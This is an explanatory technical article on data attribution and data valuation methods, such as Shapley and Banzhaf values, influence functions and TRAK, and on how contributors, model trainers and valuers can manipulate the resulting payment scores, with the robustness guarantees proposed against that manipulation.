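# Data attribution and data valuation methods that resist manipulation

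## How training data is scored, and what a guarantee can mean

Data attribution scores how much each training example affected something a machine-learning model does, such as one prediction or one generated song. Data valuation scores how much each example, or each person or company that supplied examples, adds to the model's overall performance, often to decide what to pay for the data. Both depend on a counterfactual, which is what the model would have been like without the data. Researchers took most of their tools from the older fields of cooperative game theory, which has rules for dividing a joint product among the people who made it, and robust statistics, which has formulas for how far an estimate moves when one observation is removed.

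Engineers use the scores to find mislabelled or poisoned examples and to work out which data caused a model's error. The scores also increasingly affect payment, most clearly in music. In September 2025 the Swedish rights society STIM launched a licence for AI companies. The licence requires a service to use neutral third-party technology that traces each AI output back to the human works that influenced it, according to *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* by CISAC, the international confederation of such societies. STIM splits the fee for training equally among the licensed works and ties the fee for generated music to attribution, though it calls the method "relatively new and untested" and keeps a fallback rule. In July 2026 SOCAN, the Canadian society for songwriters and publishers, announced a collaboration with the company Musical AI (SOCAN, 2026). Music Business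 Worldwide's *Canada's SOCAN names Musical AI as its attribution partner* reports that the company's tool estimates what proportion of a generated track traces back to particular recordings and compositions. SOCAN is still testing whether such tools are accurate and reliable enough to support payment.

The firms that score training data have owners with their own interests. In June 2026, Warner Music Group (2026) announced an agreement to buy Sureel, STIM's preferred attribution provider. Warner says Sureel will keep operating as a standalone platform, but a company with a very large catalogue would still own the firm that measures whose music an AI model drew on.

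*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) lists three uses for scores: a group of contributors may be paid according to the sum of its values, an example may earn credit according to its rank, or a filter may remove the lowest-scoring fraction of the data. A defence that keeps ranks stable can still leave the payments open to distortion, and people have methods for distorting them.

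### Utility, marginal contribution and semivalues

Data valuation begins with a utility function. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) write N for the full training set, n for the number of examples in it, and U(S) for the performance score of a model trained only on the subset S. For a classifier, the score is usually accuracy on examples held back from training. An "example" can also stand for a contributor who supplies a whole dataset.

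U(S) depends on the data and also on the learning algorithm and performance metric that someone chooses. Diehl and Wilson give the example of an analyst who fits an ordinary least-squares regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records. On any subset of fewer than 100 records, the regression has no unique solution, so U(S) is undefined until the analyst decides how to handle such subsets, perhaps by switching to a regularised regression or by scoring each one as if it were empty. Both choices are defensible, and neither changes the model that the analyst deploys.

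The marginal contribution of example i to a subset S is U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S), the change in utility when i is added. It depends heavily on what S already contains, because a record adds a lot to a set that lacks its information but nothing to a set that already holds a copy. The simplest value, leave-one-out, uses only one subset. It is U(N) − U(N \ {i}), the utility lost by removing i from the full training set N.

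A semivalue averages over many subsets instead:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w_{|S|}\,\bigl(U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\bigr),\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}\,w_k=1.$$

The weight w depends only on how many examples S contains, and is never negative. There are $\binom{n-1}{k}$ subsets of size k that leave out i, so the condition on the right makes all the weights add up to one. Three choices of weight give the three values that recur in the literature:

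- leave-one-out: $w_{n-1}=1$, and every other weight is zero;
- Shapley: $w_k = 1/\bigl(n\binom{n-1}{k}\bigr)$;
- Banzhaf: $w_k = 1/2^{\,n-1}$ for every k.

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) describes these weights as the result of drawing a subset size at random, then averaging i's marginal contribution over all subsets of that size. Shapley draws the size uniformly, while Banzhaf draws it from a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n − 1 coin tosses. With 1,000 examples, nearly all the Banzhaf weight falls on subsets of between 450 and 550 examples. Shapley puts only about a tenth of its weight there and another tenth on subsets of fewer than 100 examples. Those small subsets are the ones for which Diehl and Wilson's analyst had to invent values of U.

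The traditional reason for preferring one set of weights to another is axiomatic. The Shapley value is the only one that meets four conditions, which Wang and Jia set out. First, an example that adds the same amount c to every subset has value c. Second, two examples that contribute identically to every subset have equal values. Third, values add when utilities add. Fourth, all the values sum to U(N), which is called efficiency. Semivalues satisfy the first three conditions but may fail the fourth. Wang and Jia, following earlier work, think this matters little in machine learning, because test accuracy is not money and many uses need only a ranking. That is fair for cleaning a dataset, but someone dividing a fixed pot of royalties needs shares that add up, and has to rescale Banzhaf values first.

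### A game with three holders

A small example shows what the weights do. Holders A and B each have a copy of the same record, which is worth 0.6 to the model. Holder C has a different record, which adds 0.3 to whatever is already there. So U is 0.6 for A alone, for B alone and for A and B together, 0.3 for C alone, and 0.9 for any group that includes C and at least one of the other two. A can join four possible groups:

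| Group that A joins | A's marginal contribution | Leave-one-out weight | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0.6 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| B and C | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Multiplying down the columns gives A a leave-one-out value of 0, a Shapley value of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and a Banzhaf value of 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. B's values are the same by symmetry. C adds 0.3 to every group, so its value is 0.3 under all three rules.

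Oddly, leave-one-out gives A and B no credit for the most useful record in the game, because removing either holder leaves the other's copy in place. Shapley and Banzhaf divide the record's 0.6 between A and B in the same way here, but the two methods can differ. If three records are worth 0.9 together and nothing unless all three are present, each has a leave-one-out value of 0.9, a Shapley value of 0.3 and a Banzhaf value of 0.225. Only the Shapley values sum to 0.9.

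### Differentiating one trained model

All of these definitions call for models trained on other subsets of the data. A second family of methods trains once and uses calculus to estimate what retraining would have done. Its founding formula is the influence function. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, derive it by giving one example slightly more or less weight in the training loss and following how the best parameters shift. Let θ be the trained parameters, ℓ(z_i; θ) the loss on training example z_i, and f any quantity of interest, such as the loss on one test example. Removing z_i changes f by approximately

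$$f(\theta_{-i})-f(\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_i;\theta).$$

The rightmost term, the gradient ∇ℓ(z_i; θ), is the pull of example i on the parameters. At the end of training the pulls of all the examples cancel out, so removing one leaves the rest unbalanced. The inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, converts this imbalance into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less. The gradient ∇f converts that change into a change in the quantity of interest, and 1/n is the weight of one example in the average.

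The formula is easy to check by hand when the "model" is just the mean of ten numbers. Suppose the mean is 5 and one of the numbers is 14. With half the squared distance as the loss, the curvature is 1 and the gradient for the 14 is 5 − 14 = −9, so the formula predicts that removing the 14 moves the mean by −9/10 = −0.9. The mean of the other nine numbers is 4, so the actual change is −1. The estimate is 0.1 too small in size because the formula is a linear approximation and doesn't account for the extra weight the other nine numbers carry once the 14 is removed. Dividing the estimate by one minus the example's leverage corrects this error exactly. Leverage, or self-influence, is an example's influence on itself. Here it is 1/10, so the corrected estimate is −0.9/0.9 = −1. In larger models, leverage is high for examples unlike the rest.

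TRAK applies a similar formula to neural networks. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, first replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained parameters, which turns the problem into logistic regression with gradients as the inputs. They then multiply each gradient by a random matrix P to compress it. The survey by Deng and colleagues records the scale of the compression in one language-model experiment: from 300 million parameters to 4,000 numbers. For a single trained model, the score of training example i for an output of interest z is

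$$\tau_i(z)=\phi(z)^{\top}\,(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\,\phi_i\,(1-p_i),\qquad \phi(z)=P^{\top}\nabla f(z;\theta).$$

Here f is the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer. φ(z) and φ_i are the compressed gradients of f for the output of interest and for training example i. Their product, adjusted by the matrix between them, measures how far the two push the model in the same direction. Φ stacks the compressed gradients of all the training examples, so the inverse matrix, like the inverse Hessian in the influence function, discounts directions in which many examples already push. The last factor is 1 − p_i, where p_i is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example i. This factor is 0.01 when p_i is 0.99, compared with 0.5 when p_i is 0.5. A positive score marks a helpful example, one whose removal would lower f.

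Park and colleagues start from a logistic-regression formula with a leverage correction in its denominator. They dropped the correction after finding that it had little effect on their estimates. They found this on ordinary benchmark data, but a contributor can deliberately write records with high leverage. The full method also averages over several models and sets small scores to zero.

Researchers usually judge these estimates by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between what the scores predict for models trained on random subsets of the data and what those models actually do. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), which presents an open-source library, compared nine versions of the gradient-based methods. Influence functions did well on logistic regression but poorly on neural networks, where TRAK had the best LDS. All nine did about as well as random guessing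 at predicting the effect of removing a single example from a neural network. *STRIDE* (2026), which models how data shifts a network's internal activations, has since overtaken TRAK in language model pre-training, where it reported the best LDS so far.

Retraining methods measure how a model actually changes when it is trained on different data, but they take a lot of compute, and the randomness of training affects the result. Gradient methods approximate this change with less compute but require access to the model's internals, as *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) points out, so a songwriter who doubts a gradient-based score usually can't recompute it.

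### Cost in training runs

Park and colleagues measure computation by the number of models trained as well as in hours. The number of models does not depend on hardware, and training takes up most of the time for large models. From here on, we measure computation in training runs, where one run is one full training of the model.

An influence function needs one training run, plus a gradient for every training example. TRAK needs between a few runs and about a hundred. Leave-one-out values for all n examples need n + 1. Exact Shapley or Banzhaf values need one run for every subset, or 2ⁿ in total, which is more than a billion for thirty contributors. Sampling subsets at random reduces the number. According to the survey by Deng and colleagues, the standard sampling estimator for Shapley values needs on the order of n² log n runs, and the best one for Banzhaf values needs on the order of n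 log n. For 1,000 examples, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly seven million runs for Shapley and seven thousand for Banzhaf. *Concept Influence* (2026) says leave-one-out and Shapley values require too much computation even for small models, which is true when each example is valued separately but less true when the data is valued by contributor and there are only a dozen companies.

Checking scores also takes a lot of computation. To compute the LDS, Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the training set, 500 runs in all, before they could tell whether any method's scores were right.

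### Four grades of protection

Claims that a scoring method is "robust" can mean very different things, and the proposed defences fall into four grades.

The strongest guarantee is a *worst-case theorem*, which states that for every change in a stated set, the score or the ranking moves by no more than a stated amount. Wang and Jia's safety margin, which they use to argue for the Banzhaf value, is of this kind. It is the smallest total error in the measured utilities that can reverse the ranking of two clearly distinguishable examples. They chose a worst-case definition because the distribution of training noise is hard to analyze even in one-dimensional linear regression, and because the errors might come from hardware faults, software bugs or an attacker. Any such theorem covers only the changes in its stated set. The safety margin covers errors in U while the examples stay fixed. A contributor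 who registers under a second name changes N, so the theorem does not apply, however large the margin.

A *first-order approximation* uses a derivative to predict the effect of a change. The influence function is exact for an infinitesimal change in one example's weight, but for a whole example it gave −0.9 instead of −1. Without a separate bound on the error, a small derivative doesn't guarantee that a large change will have a small effect, and attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. The survey by Deng and colleagues also cites work showing that, in deep networks, influence functions approximate a different quantity from the leave-one-out effect, so even an accurate approximation may not predict what happens when an example is removed.

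Many results are *statistical statements about averages*. For example, a sampling estimator may guarantee that its values lie within ε of the true ones with probability at least 1 − δ, where the probability is over the random subsets that the valuer draws. Other results average over random seeds, or over noise with an assumed distribution. These results protect well against chance errors, but a manipulator can deliberately look for rare failures that have little effect on the average.

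The last kind of evidence is a *measured result against particular attacks*. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that inflated compensation by 185% to 643%, which is enough to show that the attacked method is vulnerable. Measurements of a defence are weaker evidence, because they show only that it stops the attacks tested, and the next attacker will know about the defence. Even this limited evidence is scarce because, as *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) observes, research on attribution rarely considers participants who manipulate their scores while keeping their data useful.

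## Where scores can be manipulated, and by how much

A contributor's payment depends on the examples it submits, the number of names it submits them under, what it reports during the valuation, the trained model that produces the scores, and the data and metric used to test that model. Different people control these inputs, and protecting one usually leaves the others open to manipulation.

| What the adversary changes | Who can do it | What they gain |
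|---|---|---|
| Content of the examples | a contributor | more money for the same amount of data |
| Number of copies or identities | a contributor | several payments for one dataset |
| Reports sent during the valuation | a contributor whose data or costs are private | a higher measured value or a higher price |
| The trained model | the company that trains it and computes the scores | high scores for chosen examples, which survive an audit |
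| The evaluation set or metric | the buyer, or whoever runs the valuation | a smaller bill, or money for a favoured contributor |

*A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) uses the term "revenue competition attacks" for cases where contributors duplicate their data or trade under several names. According to *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025), false reports can inflate any data value that is additive in the utility function, which includes all semivalues. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) treats identities and reports as "complementary attack surfaces", since a contributor can submit false reports under one name or truthful reports under several.

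### Contributors who alter their examples

Wang and colleagues studied an attack in which a data supplier changes only the content of its examples. The developer retrains its model periodically and pays its suppliers after each round. Most of the data carries over between rounds, so an attacker who has studied the last model knows a good deal about the next one. The attacker cannot see other suppliers' data, the evaluation examples, the model's parameters or anyone's scores. It can make only small changes to genuine examples, because the developer would easily spot crude fakes. One version of the attacker knows how the developer trains and what kind of data it uses, while the other can only send inputs to the current model and read its predictions.

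The developer pays by a top-k rule. For each evaluation example, it ranks all the training examples by score and pays the same fixed amount for each of the top 100. This is sensible because the randomness of training makes small scores unreliable. But the example in 101st place earns nothing, so an attacker profits by raising a few examples into the top 100, whatever happens to the rest. In the main image tests, the attacker supplied 100 of the 11,000 examples, and when it was honest it collected about 1% of the money, roughly its share of the data.

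The attacker who could only query the model made money in all five test settings. The last column below shows the manipulation gain, a contributor's payment after the attack divided by its payment when honest.

| Data and model | Scoring method | Honest share of payments | Share after the attack | Manipulation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST handwritten digits, logistic regression | influence function | 0.98% | 6.31% | 6.44 |
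| Digits, a smaller set of the same kind, small neural network | Shapley value | 1.12% | 2.18% | 1.95 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | TRAK | 1.12% | 6.68% | 5.96 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet-18 network | TRAK | 0.95% | 1.76% | 1.85 |
| Shakespeare text, NanoGPT language model | TRAK | 0.35% | 0.92% | 2.63 |

Payments rose to between 185% and 644% of the honest level. The better-informed attacker, which Wang and colleagues tried only on the images, gained between 2.17 and 4.56. Oddly, it did worse than the query-only attacker in both MNIST settings, so the attack doesn't depend on inside knowledge of the data.

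As a control, Wang and colleagues made random changes of equal size to the same images. On MNIST, these barely changed the share, which went from 0.98% to 0.97% with logistic regression and from 1.12% to 1.17% with the convolutional network. With ResNet-18 it rose from 0.95% to 1.25%, more than a third of the increase the real attack achieved there. Either random noise raises the share in that setting or the measurement is noisy, and in both cases the 1.85 is weaker evidence of the attacker's skill than the 6.44.

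Keeping the model's parameters secret helped only a little. An attacker with full access to them gained 6.62 with logistic regression and 2.34 with ResNet-18, while one that could only query the model gained 6.44 and 1.85. Hiding the scoring method did not help either. Without knowing the method, the attacker roughly doubled its payment or better on the Digits data under Shapley values, influence functions and TRAK. Training on cropped and distorted copies of every image cut the query-only attacker's gain to 2.90 for logistic regression but raised it to 5.29 for ResNet-18. Paying only for evaluation examples that the model gets right still left gains of between 2.1 and 8.4.

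The largest test used 60,000 images from the Tiny ImageNet collection, of which the attacker supplied 100. The query-only attacker multiplied its share of the payments by 6.2, from 0.09% to 0.56%, and the better-informed attacker multiplied it by 20.1, to 1.81%. These ratios look alarming partly because the attacker's share without manipulation was so small. All the models tested were small, including a NanoGPT with four layers that writes one character at a time, and nobody appears to have published a test of these attacks on a large language model since.

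### Why unusual examples score high

The attack works because unusual examples tend to get large scores. In the earlier average of ten numbers, the 14 had a pull of −9, while a 5.1 would have had a pull of only −0.1. TRAK has the same tendency, because its factor 1 − p is larger for examples that the model predicts with little confidence. Statisticians knew this long before anyone used influence to set payments for data, and Wang and colleagues point out that one of the first uses of influence functions was to find outliers.

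A score can also be large in magnitude but negative. A mislabelled photograph is unusual, but it usually pushes the model towards wrong predictions, and no payment is made for that under the top-k rule. The altered images in these experiments kept their correct labels and looked almost the same as the originals.

Shapley values contain no gradients, yet payments under them still nearly doubled, so better gradient formulas alone would not solve the problem. Some outliers also deserve their high scores. A hospital's few records of a rare disease are outliers for a model trained without any, and they may be the most valuable data the developer can buy. A developer who caps or discards high scores will stop some attackers but underpay that hospital.

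There is a possible gap in the attacker's plan, since it studies the old model but the developer computes payments on a new one, trained on data that includes the attacker's own changes. Wang and colleagues prove that for influence functions this gap shrinks as the dataset grows. Suppose training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples, and someone then alters one example. Let L be the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the parameters move, and m the least curvature of the loss in any direction. The new best parameters θ̂′ satisfy

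$$\|\hat\theta'-\hat\theta\|\;\le\;\frac{4L}{mn}.$$

An influence score is a product of two gradients and an inverse Hessian. When the parameters shift by order 1/n, each of these factors also shifts by order 1/n, and so does the score of every example, altered or not. Altering k examples shifts the scores by O(k/n). An altered example that would have scored high on the old model will therefore score high on the new one. Payers normally want this stability in a scoring method, but it also lets the attacker plan ahead.

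The proof needs a loss that curves upward in every direction, which regularised logistic regression has but neural networks do not. One term in the bound also grows as 1/m³. With m = 0.01 that factor is a million, and 11,000 examples are not enough to make the bound small. The theorem plausibly explains why the attack survives retraining on the four neural networks tested, but the evidence that it does comes from the measured payments.

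### A company that alters its own model

The company that computes the scores may have reasons to manipulate them. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) considers a company that trains the model, scores the data and secretly favours one supplier. The company changes only the model's parameters, not the training data, test set or influence formula, so that a chosen example ranks near the top while accuracy stays close to that of an honestly trained model. An auditor who recomputes the scores from the delivered model will get exactly the same figures as the company.

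Inventing the scores outright would be riskier. For logistic regression with d features, a correctly computed table of scores, with a row for each training example and a column for each test example, has rank at most d, so d of its columns determine all the others. An invented table will almost never have this property. Yadav and colleagues show that an auditor who can supply test examples can detect the fraud with a number of queries proportional to d, without seeing the training data.

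The attack was tested on logistic regression models trained on features from three image datasets, with the aim of moving each of 50 randomly chosen training examples into first place. With accuracy loss limited to three percentage points, it succeeded for 64% of the examples in CIFAR-10, 74% in Caltech-101 and 88% in Oxford-IIIT Pet. With no limit on accuracy loss, it succeeded for 85% to 94%, and accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points. Giving the chosen example extra weight in training never put it in first place.

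Yadav and colleagues prove that in some logistic regression problems, no choice of parameters puts a particular example in the top k. The attack also works less well for the very top ranks when the scores are computed on test examples the company has not seen, so auditors benefit from using their own test examples.

Manipulating scores can affect fairness as well as payment. Some developers reweight training data by influence scores to make a model fairer. Yadav and colleagues altered the starting model without changing any of its predicted labels, and the final models became less fair, with a difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions up to 16% worse than without the attack.

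They suggest two defences but test neither. The company could supply a cryptographic proof that it trained the model honestly. Or an auditor with the training data could check that the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, as the influence formula assumes. In an altered model they generally won't. This check suits logistic regression, but the gradients of large networks rarely sum to zero even after honest training, so it would wrongly flag many honest companies.

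All these results are for linear models with at most about 206,000 parameters. Yadav and colleagues left large models to future work, and nobody appears to have run such a test on a large language model since.

### One participant in distributed training

In distributed training, also called federated learning, participants keep their data and send a central server changes to a shared model, so the payer never sees the examples. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures what one dishonest participant in ten can do in this setting. Each participant held about 3,000 images from only some of the classes. The attacker, usually the participant that would have scored lowest without cheating, mixed in a small amount of synthetic data from classes it lacked. It could see the shared model in each round and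 work out roughly what kind of scoring rule the server used, but could not see anyone else's data or interfere with the server.

The server scored participants with a version of the Shapley value. Across three image datasets and three network architectures, the attacker rose from tenth place to between second and seventh. It ended with between 7% and 17% of the credit, compared with 10% under an equal split. Ranks are a safer measure than shares because the researchers subtract the lowest score from everyone's before computing shares. This tends to put the last-place participant near zero, which makes a gain in share from manipulation meaningless. Cruder forms of cheating, such as flipping labels or sending noise, never got the attacker above seventh. Participants who already ranked high gained little.

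The researchers describe the model's accuracy as nearly unchanged, which is fair for six of the nine combinations, where it moved by less than three percentage points. Of the other three, two fell by 3.6 and 4.4 points and one rose by 7.1. The rise makes it harder to call this manipulation, because a participant whose synthetic data fills a gap and improves the model has contributed something and perhaps ought to be paid. But accuracy fell in six of the nine combinations while the attacker's rank improved in all nine, so most of the time the payer got no improvement in return for the extra credit.

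The study tested one standard defence, geometry-based trimming, in which the server discards updates that lie far from the bulk of the others. In three combinations of dataset and network, trimming caught the attacker in at most 2% of rounds, whereas a server that picked one participant in ten at random would catch the attacker 10% of the time. At most 2% of the updates that trimming discarded came from the attacker.

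Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz (2025), in *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces*, found a similar pattern when they tested 11 widely used defences on five datasets in a simulated market where sellers earn money whenever the defence accepts their update. No such market yet operates at scale. The defences tended to reject honest sellers with unusual data and accept coordinated dishonest sellers whose updates resembled each other. Dishonest sellers who adapted to the defence's decisions lost money at first, broke even after about 31 rounds, and from then on had about a 60% chance of acceptance. Influence scores favour unusual data and these defences tend to reject it, but neither method separates honest sellers from dishonest ones.

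These experiments also used small models. The ICML study tested nothing larger than standard image classifiers, and Song and colleagues used four-layer image networks and similarly small models for text and tables.

### Choosing the test

Whoever chooses the evaluation set can change how much sellers are paid without altering the data or the model. *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces* (2022) points out that adding adversarial examples to the evaluation set should make a dataset of adversarial examples more valuable. Song and colleagues list three reasons a buyer might slant the evaluation set: it may secretly own one of the sellers, so that its payments come back to it; it may want to accept fewer sellers and pay less; or it may want to deprive a favoured seller's competitors of income until they leave the market. Running the valuation on secure hardware doesn't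 prevent this, because the hardware would still compute the scores from the slanted set.

*SecDVA* (2026), a cryptographic protocol for valuing data before a sale, accounts for dishonest sellers and buyers. It keeps the data, the test set and the model hidden from everyone except their owners, partly because a party that sees them could use them to distort the value. But it assumes that the trading platform will follow the protocol to protect its reputation. Guarding against a company that profits from the scores it computes, like the one in Yadav and colleagues' experiments, would require a different safeguard.

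Diehl and Wilson show that the person running a valuation can manipulate scores through the choice of utility function. A valuer can compute scores under several defensible definitions of utility and publish the set that favours a friend, often with little more work than an honest valuer would need to compare them. In a credit dataset, the median example's Shapley payout changed by about five times the average payout, depending only on how the valuer treated small subsets, and some examples' payouts changed by as much as fifteen times the average. Across all their datasets, between 2% and 5% of examples could move into or out of the lowest-scoring tenth, which a filter might delete.

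Banzhaf rankings moved much less than Shapley rankings when the treatment of small subsets changed, but about as much when the metric changed. Leave-one-out values ignore small subsets. Their ranking stays the same under any rescaling of the metric that preserves order, such as replacing the mean squared error with its square root, although the payouts can change. Switching to a metric that orders results differently can change the ranking for any of these values. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) reports datasets in which the ranking changes substantially between accuracy and the F1 score, a metric that balances missed cases against false alarms.

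A valuer who cannot change the metric may still be able to change the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim and not report the others. Diehl and Wilson suggest that contributors agree on the utility function, or that regulators limit the acceptable choices. Either would leave a dishonest valuer fewer options, provided the parties settle the matter before anyone sees the scores.

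## Banzhaf values: resistance to errors in the measured utility

Measured utilities are rarely exact, even with a fixed metric and evaluation set. Two neural networks trained on the same subset with different random seeds will usually differ in accuracy. A valuation that needs thousands of these scores accumulates many small errors, and a faulty machine or an attacker can add larger ones. Wang and Jia proved that, of all semivalues, the Banzhaf value keeps its ranking under the largest total error, whatever the source.

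### Which pairs the theorem covers

If two examples are equally useful, the slightest error will determine which ranks higher under any scoring rule. Wang and Jia therefore consider only pairs with a clear difference in usefulness. For two examples i and j and a subset S that contains neither, U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S ∪ {j}) is how much better the model does when i is added to S than when j is. The pair is τ-distinguishable if this difference, averaged over all subsets S of the same size, is at least τ for every size from 0 to n − 2.

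This condition is hard to meet. In the earlier game with three holders, A and B have copies of a record worth 0.6, and C has a different record that adds 0.3 to any dataset. On its own, A's record adds 0.3 more than C's. Once B has joined, A's record adds nothing and C's still adds 0.3. No positive τ satisfies the condition for this pair, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Nor does it apply to any two examples where one is more useful in small datasets and the other in large ones.

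For a pair that does qualify, the difference between the two values is a weighted sum of comparisons:

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} a_{|S|}\,\bigl(U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S\cup\{j\})\bigr),\qquad a_s=w_s+w_{s+1}.$$

Here w is the semivalue's weight for each subset size. Two weights are added because each comparison appears once through subsets that contain neither example and once through subsets that already contain one of them. For every semivalue, the weights a sum to 1 over all S, so a τ-distinguishable pair has a gap of at least τ under leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf, but the three differ in how easily errors can close that gap.

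### The safety margin

Let x(S) be the error in the measured U(S). Wang and Jia define the total error as the square root of the sum of x(S)² over all 2ⁿ subsets. The safety margin is the smallest total error that can close the gap for at least one τ-distinguishable pair. Their general formula simplifies to τ divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights a, which gives these results:

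| Value | Safety margin | With 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $\tau$ | $1\,\tau$ |
| Shapley | $\tau\,(n-1)\big/\sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{n-2}\binom{n-2}{k}^{-1}}$ | about $13\,\tau$ |
| Banzhaf | $\tau\,2^{\,n/2-1}$ | $512\,\tau$ |

These constants overstate robustness by a factor of √2 for every semivalue, so the ratios between them still hold. The proof counts one altered utility per comparison, but an attacker can alter two, lowering the score of the model trained with i and raising the score of the model trained with j. Suppose the two utilities behind a leave-one-out ranking are 0.80 and 0.70. Moving both to 0.75 produces a tie with an error of 0.071 in Euclidean norm, whereas changing only one requires an error of 0.10.

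Equal weights resist errors best because an attacker will put errors where the weights are largest. When comparing examples i and j in a set of 20, the Shapley value gives its largest weight, 1/19, to two comparisons. One is between a model trained on i alone and a model trained on j alone, and the other is between a model trained on everything except j and a model trained on everything except i. If the Shapley values of i and j differ by 0.01, shifting the four utilities involved by 0.0475 each erases the difference, since 4 × 0.0475 / 19 = 0.01. Two of those four models have seen only one training example, so an odd score from them would surprise nobody. Leave-one-out is even more fragile, since erasing a difference of 0.01 takes a shift of only 0.005 in each of two utilities.

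The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to each of 2¹⁸ = 262,144 comparisons. The four errors that reversed the Shapley ranking would move the Banzhaf gap by less than a millionth. Because accuracy lies between 0 and 1, falsifying one model's score can move the gap by at most 1/262,144. To close a gap of 0.01, the attacker would have to falsify the scores of at least 2,622 models.

The general proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. Banzhaf ties for most robust with some unusual semivalues whose weights alternate between even and odd subset sizes. Wang and Jia exclude these because there is no natural reason to treat a subset of 11 examples differently from subsets of 10 and 12.

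### Small errors in every utility

The size of the 512τ margin depends on how the errors are added up. Suppose instead that every measured utility may be wrong by up to η. Each comparison involves two utilities, so it can shift by at most 2η. The weights a sum to 1, so the gap between the two values can also shift by at most 2η. For every semivalue, the ranking therefore cannot change when η is below τ/2.

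No semivalue can do better than this, either. If the error lowers the utility of every model trained with i but without j by η, and raises that of every model trained with j but without i by η, the gap shrinks by exactly 2η for any weights. With 20 examples there are 2²⁰ utilities, and an error of τ/2 in each gives a total error of 1,024 × τ/2 = 512τ. The large Banzhaf margin therefore amounts to a tolerance of τ/2 per model.

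The Banzhaf value's worst-case advantage is against errors concentrated on a few subsets. It also helps on average with independent random errors, which largely cancel out when many utilities have equal weight. It gives no extra protection against a consistent bias, such as evaluation software that scores every model trained on i's data slightly too high.

Wang and Jia also prove that the Banzhaf values themselves, and not only their order, change less than those of any other semivalue for a given total error. That would matter for payments, but the proof does not cover the rescaled shares that would be used to divide a fixed budget.

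### Changes that are not measurement errors

The theorem doesn't cover a contributor who edits its examples or registers under a second name. Models trained on edited data behave differently, so each measured U(S) is a correct score for the edited dataset, and the safety margin doesn't limit how far the true utilities can move.

A change of utility function is a borderline case of error in the measured utility. The theorem helps explain why Banzhaf rankings in Diehl and Wilson's experiments withstood changes in the treatment of small subsets but not changes of metric. Changing the treatment of small subsets affected only those with less than a tenth of the data, to which Banzhaf gives almost no weight, while a new metric altered the utilities of subsets of every size.

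*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* found that, on a dataset of Titanic passengers, Banzhaf's ranking was clearly more stable under a change of metric than that of Shapley or a third semivalue. It attributes this to Banzhaf putting its weight on the middle subset sizes, where the alternative metrics agreed most closely. On a breast cancer dataset, the metrics agreed at all sizes and the three semivalues were about equally stable. Any advantage under a change of metric therefore depends on the dataset, and the safety margin doesn't guarantee it.

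### Reusing every training run

Exact Banzhaf values need 2ⁿ training runs. Wang and Jia's alternative, the Maximum Sample Reuse estimator, works as follows:

1. Toss a fair coin for each of the n examples, and put the example in the subset if the coin lands heads.
2. Train a model on that subset and record its utility. Repeat until there are m models.
3. For each example i, take the average utility of the models that had i in their subset, and subtract the average utility of the models that did not.

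Because the coin flips are independent, the rest of the subset has the same distribution whether or not i is in it. The difference between the two averages therefore estimates i's average marginal contribution over all subsets. In the three-holder game, the average utility is 0.75 for the four subsets with A and 0.45 for the four without. The difference, 0.3, is A's exact Banzhaf value.

Every model contributes to the estimate for every example. The more obvious approach is to train one model with example i and one without it on the same random subset of the other examples, but that pair can be used only to value i, so valuing all n examples takes about n times as many runs. Wang and Jia show that no way of drawing subsets allows every model to be reused for every example when estimating the Shapley value.

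The estimator comes with a guarantee. All n estimates are within ε of the true values, except with probability at most δ, if the number of training runs is at least

$$m=\frac{32}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{5n}{\delta}.$$

This is of order log(n/δ)/ε². The earlier figure of n log n is for a stricter target, where the combined error of all the examples must stay below ε.

With 1,000 examples, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 11.5 and 32/ε² is 320,000, so the guarantee needs about 3.7 million training runs. With a million examples it would need 5.9 million. The number of examples hardly matters, but precision matters a lot, because halving ε quadruples the number of runs.

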